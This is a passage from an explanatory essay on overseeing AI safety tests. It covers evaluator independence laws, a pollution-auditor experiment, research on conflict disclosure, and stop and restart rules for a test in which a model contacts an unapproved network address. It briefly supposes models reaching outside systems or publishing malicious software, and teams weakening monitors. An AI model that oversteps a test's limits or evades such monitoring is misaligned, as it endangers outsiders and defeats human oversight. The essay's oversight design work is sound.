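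5. The company can dispute the findings or fix the problem, and the evaluator then tests the system again. Other evaluators, also paid from the fund, can review a disputed finding.

An evaluator in this scheme could report that it didn't have enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice to the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues borrow parts of this design from the board that oversees American company auditors and from the fees that drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews. Researchers have tested a similar separation with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

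The scheme would largely remove evaluators' incentive to please a company so that it invites them back, because the administrator would send the invitations. It wouldn't help the engineer on Thursday, because the evaluator would report findings and leave enforcement to regulators and courts. It would also require a law and enough qualified evaluators for the administrator to choose from. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could gain from a larger market. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes a central body for accreditation and funding, because companies now either evaluate themselves or select the evaluator.

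Kalkar and colleagues note that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025, so it would struggle to meet the open letter's condition on other significant business if it evaluated Anthropic's models.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No American law yet requires an AI company to let an outside evaluator stop a test. Kalkar and colleagues list several new laws and proposals, most of which deal with who may call themselves an evaluator and how often they should look:

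| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large developers need an annual audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 | Probably the developer, since the law names no agency to approve auditors |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Evaluators can apply for state designation, but no company has to use one | The company, if it wants an evaluation |
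| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | None for companies, as the pilot is voluntary | The state approves up to five evaluators |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | The largest developers would need an assessment every six months | The Commerce Department would license evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors | The company |

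Illinois comes closest to a real obligation, requiring auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies. If the developer hires and pays the auditor, much will depend on what "financially independent" means in practice, because an auditor could own no shares in a developer and still rely on it for next year's contract. Kalkar and colleagues don't describe any power for the auditor to halt a test or a release.

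California's scheme gives companies a way to find qualified evaluators but does not require them to hire one. A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In Connecticut, a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives companies a reason to take part but also to want a lenient evaluator.

The FRONTIER AI Act would go further by requiring assessments and licensing evaluators. But a licence alone wouldn't stop the developer that pays for an assessment from shopping around among licensed evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the bill mentions neither a common fund nor any power for evaluators to stop a test. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let the government act on an evaluation only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that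 could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so a strange address in a log would not be nearly enough.

The White House accord has the nearest deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. OpenAI already presents its pilot as part of its commitments under the accord. Since the companies do the hiring, they will presumably choose and pay the auditors. The published commitments don't give the auditors the power to stop a test. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

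## Which separations of roles would AI oversight need, and what would they cost?

Under the White House accord, AI companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, have done so since 1996, and an experiment there measured how badly this worked and how much a different arrangement helped.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants typically paid less for an audit than the measurements cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of them.

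Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- Appointment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Pay: a central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover honest work. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
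- Checks: engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy bonus: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

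Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. The same firms were more truthful when their incentives changed, which is good evidence for making overseers structurally independent rather than looking for people of better character.

The plants also polluted less under the new system, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, so it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator could cut off their electricity and often did after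 severe violations. An honest report about an AI model may achieve less if nobody who reads it can penalise the company.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could collect a higher fee without taking the measurements if nobody checked, and auditors known for leniency would still win more work if they weren't assigned at random.

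They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions. The study lasted two years, which is too short to show whether the engineers doing the checks would eventually collude with the auditors. Pollution audits are also easier to check than audits of AI models, because an engineer can measure the same pipe again, while no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is.

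### Why disclosing a conflict can make things worse

Disclosing the conflict would be easier than separating the roles. If the executive knew about the engineer's bonus, they could be more sceptical when the engineer called the strange address harmless.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this idea with jars of coins. Students saw each jar briefly from a distance, then guessed its value with advice from other students who had examined it closely. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average. These advisers suggested $20.16 on average when the guessers didn't know about the conflict, and $24.16 when they did. Disclosure also made the guesses less accurate.

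*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) repeated the test with house prices. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated their own private estimates by about $31,000 when the conflict was secret and $52,000 when they had disclosed it. Guessers discounted the advice by about $11,000 when the conflict was secret and $26,000 when it was disclosed, but the larger discount didn't cancel out the extra exaggeration. Guessers who had been warned of the conflict earned over a third less than those who hadn't.

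Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty because the other person has been warned. In a related study, participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose one of two dice to roll for a prize. One die paid more than twice as much on average as the other, but some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but found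 it harder to refuse, partly because refusing would suggest that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or after a delay. An executive might feel the same awkwardness about overruling a colleague who has just disclosed a bonus.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when people can punish bad advisers or learn from repeated feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch a liar. In one, if the other person asked for sanctions, a computer automatically punished advisers who had lied. Cain helped run the original experiments, so the reply isn't neutral, but it fits the engineer's case well. The address could plausibly be harmless, and nobody could prove that the engineer didn't believe it was.

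Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In AI evaluation, though, the company under review chooses the evaluator, but the public needs the evaluator to be honest. Competition among evaluators could therefore reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat.

Disclosure is most useful to someone who can take the decision away from the person with the conflict of interest. The owner of the strange address can't do that and may never hear about the test.

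### Six things to separate

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) draws on democratic theory to argue that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. A country holds regular elections without first proving that its government is corrupt. A company could likewise give the engineer a second overseer without accusing them of anything.

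Laux distinguishes overseers who take part in a decision from those who correct it afterwards, for example by checking logs. Both kinds can lack competence or have bad incentives, so a company can't fix the problem just by adding a reviewer. It also has to decide how far to separate the reviewer from the team that wants the result. Six separations matter for AI tests.

*Appointment.* Random assignment prevents a team from picking an overseer who is relaxed about risk. Inside a company, a rota of trained staff from other teams could also keep the engineer from choosing a friend.

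An overseer should earn the same whether the test continues or stops, and the money shouldn't come from the team under review. Two of the 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* reported financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance. Paying the overseer from a common fund removes the threat of losing next year's fee, but the fund has to pay enough for the overseer to do the work properly.

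An overseer on a flat salary may still want a promotion from the manager whose release they would delay. A manager outside the release team should therefore judge the overseer's work, and outside evaluators should have to wait before taking a job at the company. Rotating overseers is weak protection on its own. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with one plant, but auditors still had to find their next client.

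The overseer needs the raw log because an engineer who selects the relevant lines can unintentionally pass on a bias. The overseer should also record a judgement before hearing the engineer's explanation or learning about Friday's deadline. Reading the evidence first reduced bias in Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiment.

*Authority to stop.* Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The engineer should keep the stop button, but someone without the engineer's stake in the test should have one too.

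Stopping a run achieves little if the person who wanted it to continue can restart it right away. Several people should have to approve a restart, including at least one who gains nothing from the result. This could also make it easier for the engineer to stop a run, since they wouldn't have to justify the whole delay alone.

These separations suit different tests and have different costs:

| Separation | AI tests it suits best | Main cost |
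|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Evaluations before a release and yearly audits, which companies can plan weeks ahead | The overseer may not know the system |
| Pay | Outside evaluations, especially those that another team can repeat | Higher fees, and staff to run the fund |
| Career | Long assignments inside a company | Fewer people will want the job |
| Information | Tests with ambiguous warning signs | More people see secrets and dangerous outputs |
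| Authority to stop | Live tests that could harm outsiders and that people can halt safely | More needless stops |
| Authority to restart | Tests that could do lasting damage | Delay while people review the evidence |

### One person to stop, several to restart

We can use the bell-curve model to estimate what a second overseer would add. Working alone, the engineer with a stake misses 64% of dangerous tests, and a neutral overseer misses 16%. Suppose they work together and either can stop a run.

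If the engineer and the neutral overseer look at separate evidence, their mistakes may be unrelated. For example, the engineer could read the model's actions while the overseer watches the network traffic. If their mistakes are unrelated and either of them can stop a run, a dangerous run continues only when both miss the danger, about 10% of the time (0.64 × 0.16). Both let a sound run continue about 83% of the time (0.99 × 0.84), so they needlessly stop about 17% of sound runs.

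If the engineer and the neutral overseer see exactly the same evidence, adding the engineer doesn't catch any more dangerous tests. Any log alarming enough to make the engineer stop a test would already have made the neutral overseer stop it. The pair therefore misses 16% of dangerous tests, the same share as the neutral overseer alone.

The table uses the same 10,000 tests as before, of which 100 are dangerous:

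| Who can stop a test | Dangerous tests missed | Sound tests stopped | Total cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone | 64 | 92 | about 6,400 |
| Either person, same evidence | 16 | 1,571 | about 3,100 |
| Either person, separate evidence | 10 | about 1,650 | about 2,700 |
| Only both together, separate evidence | 70 | about 15 | about 6,900 |

The last row shows why a company shouldn't require the two to agree before they stop a test. That rule lets the engineer veto the neutral overseer's decision to stop, and the pair does worse than the engineer alone. Letting the engineer restart a run alone would create a similar problem. If the engineer applied their usual threshold to the same evidence, they would restart many of the dangerous tests that the neutral overseer had stopped, and misses would return to 64%.

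Real pairs will probably fall between the two cases, because people who read the same log notice different things but share some blind spots. The engineer may also read less carefully once somebody else is watching. But even if the engineer stopped looking altogether, the neutral overseer would miss only 16%.

Sah and Loewenstein (2015) cite research in which second opinions improved breast cancer screening and reduced unnecessary surgery. But a second opinion that an executive can ignore is a weaker safeguard than a second person who can stop the test. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people weighed biased and unbiased advice properly only if they received both at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the bias was obvious. The bias in the engineer's opinion about the address would rarely be obvious.

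### Writing the stopping rule before the test

The engineer has to judge the strange address on Thursday with Friday's deadline in mind. On Tuesday, before the run begins, it would be easier to agree on a rule such as "stop if the model contacts any address that isn't on the approved list". The engineer would then not have to estimate a probability. Range safety officers similarly apply limits that analysts set before launch.

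Writing the rule also tests whether the team is ready. A team that can't list the practice network's addresses before the test won't be able to tell during it whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the network. If Anthropic and Irregular had drawn up such a list together, they might have discovered their misunderstanding about internet access.

A rule covers only what its writers thought of, and the instructions in the Philadelphia case left out forms. A stopping rule should therefore specify when people must stop but leave them free to stop for other reasons.

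People may also be tempted to loosen a rule during the run, for example by adding the strange address to the approved list. Anyone should be able to tighten the rule, but loosening it should need the same agreement as a restart.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its outputs and halt it. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

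Neither article requires independence. An employer could apparently comply by appointing a well-trained hiring manager who can overrule the system, even if that manager earns a bonus for filling jobs quickly. A court might decide that such oversight isn't effective, but the text doesn't mention the manager's stake in the outcome. Gujarat's auditors also had to be competent, but that requirement didn't make their reports honest.

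Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. The Act has no equivalent rule about overseers who would lose something by intervening.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring a second overseer in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so either can prevent action by refusing. But both can work for the same police force and want the same arrest. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

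These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, they are unlikely to cover the engineer's test, because the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

### Who would do what in the Friday test

The AI company could divide the engineer's test like this:

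| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the stopping rule | The engineer drafts it, and a safety manager outside the release team approves it |
| Start the run | The engineer, once the safety manager has confirmed that the network is sealed |
| Watch the run | The engineer, an automatic monitor and a second overseer from the rota |
| Stop the run | Any of the three, without asking anyone |
| Restart the run | The second overseer and the safety manager, who must both agree |
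| Decide on the release | The executive, who has to wait for a completed test |
| Check the records later | Outside evaluators, who reread a random fifth of the logs, including those of runs that nobody stopped |

On Thursday, the monitor sees an address that isn't on the list and pauses the run. The second overseer looks at the network traffic and writes down what they think. The engineer waits until then to explain that a similar address turned out to be harmless last spring. That gives them something specific to check with the person who built the network. If the address is inside the network, the second overseer and the safety manager approve the restart. If it isn't, the company warns the address's owner.

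One of the most useful changes is to postpone the release whenever a test is stopped and make the engineer's bonus independent of finishing the test. The company can do this without hiring anyone. In the model, this change alone lowers the engineer's threshold for stopping a test from 13% to about 3% and cuts missed dangers from 64% to about 33%. The engineer still isn't neutral, because they discount harm to strangers.

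Adding a second overseer costs more. A company couldn't have a second person watch every run live if it had as many as the 141,000 in Anthropic's first search. It could reserve live human oversight for tests that might reach outside systems, and rely on automatic monitors and random checks for the rest.

### Objections to separating the roles

The people who run a test usually know it best, and an outsider might not recognise a serious warning. NASA's independent engineers had this problem with Starliner. In the model, a neutral overseer working alone would do as well as the engineer with less than half the engineer's sensitivity (a d′ of about 0.9 instead of 2), assuming the stake has its full effect on the engineer's criterion. If the stake moved the criterion only a third as far, as the experiments on payoffs suggest it might, the outsider would need a d′ of about 1.8. So when a stake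 has only a modest effect, a company shouldn't replace a knowledgeable insider with an outsider who barely understands the system. It can avoid choosing between them by keeping the engineer at the desk with a stop button and adding a second person whom the engineer can inform but not overrule.

Outsiders may also stop too many tests, because they don't share the benefits of carrying on. In the example, a second overseer with separate evidence adds about 29 needless stops for each extra danger the pair catches. This is worthwhile if a missed danger is as bad as 99 needless stops, but not if it is only as bad as 10. If danger were ten times rarer and nobody adjusted their criterion, the number of needless stops per extra danger caught would rise to about 290. A second overseer therefore makes most sense for tests that could do serious harm. The company should also count that overseer's needless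 stops, since someone blamed only for accidents has a reason to stop almost everything.

Delay can also harm people outside the company, for example by holding up a useful medical tool or a fix for a security flaw. How much delay separation causes depends on what happens after a stop. If each needless stop moves the result from Friday to Monday, a 17% rate of needless stops adds an average of half a day per sound test. If the team can pause the run, check the address in two hours and carry on, the same rate adds about 20 minutes. Shorter delays do little to change the engineer's behaviour while the bonus remains, but they help much more when a neutral person can stop the run.

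An outside overseer will have stakes of their own, such as a reputation for finding problems or, as with today's embedded evaluators, the hope of being invited back. No arrangement can remove every stake, but the overseer's stake doesn't have to favour the same result as the engineer's. The auditors in Gujarat still wanted money under the new system, but they reported more honestly because a lenient report no longer helped them earn it and because somebody might check their work. Outside AI evaluators also need random checks, so that they too have a reason to report honestly.

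A model can publish malicious software in seconds, before two people could discuss whether to stop it. An automatic monitor can make the first stop, and people can then take their time deciding whether to restart. But a team that dislikes interruptions might set the monitor's sensitivity too low, much as Uber suppressed hard braking in its self-driving cars to avoid false alarms. A person outside the team should therefore approve the monitor's settings and any later change that makes it less sensitive. If even an automatic stop would come too late, the neutral overseer has to be involved in deciding whether to start the run at all.
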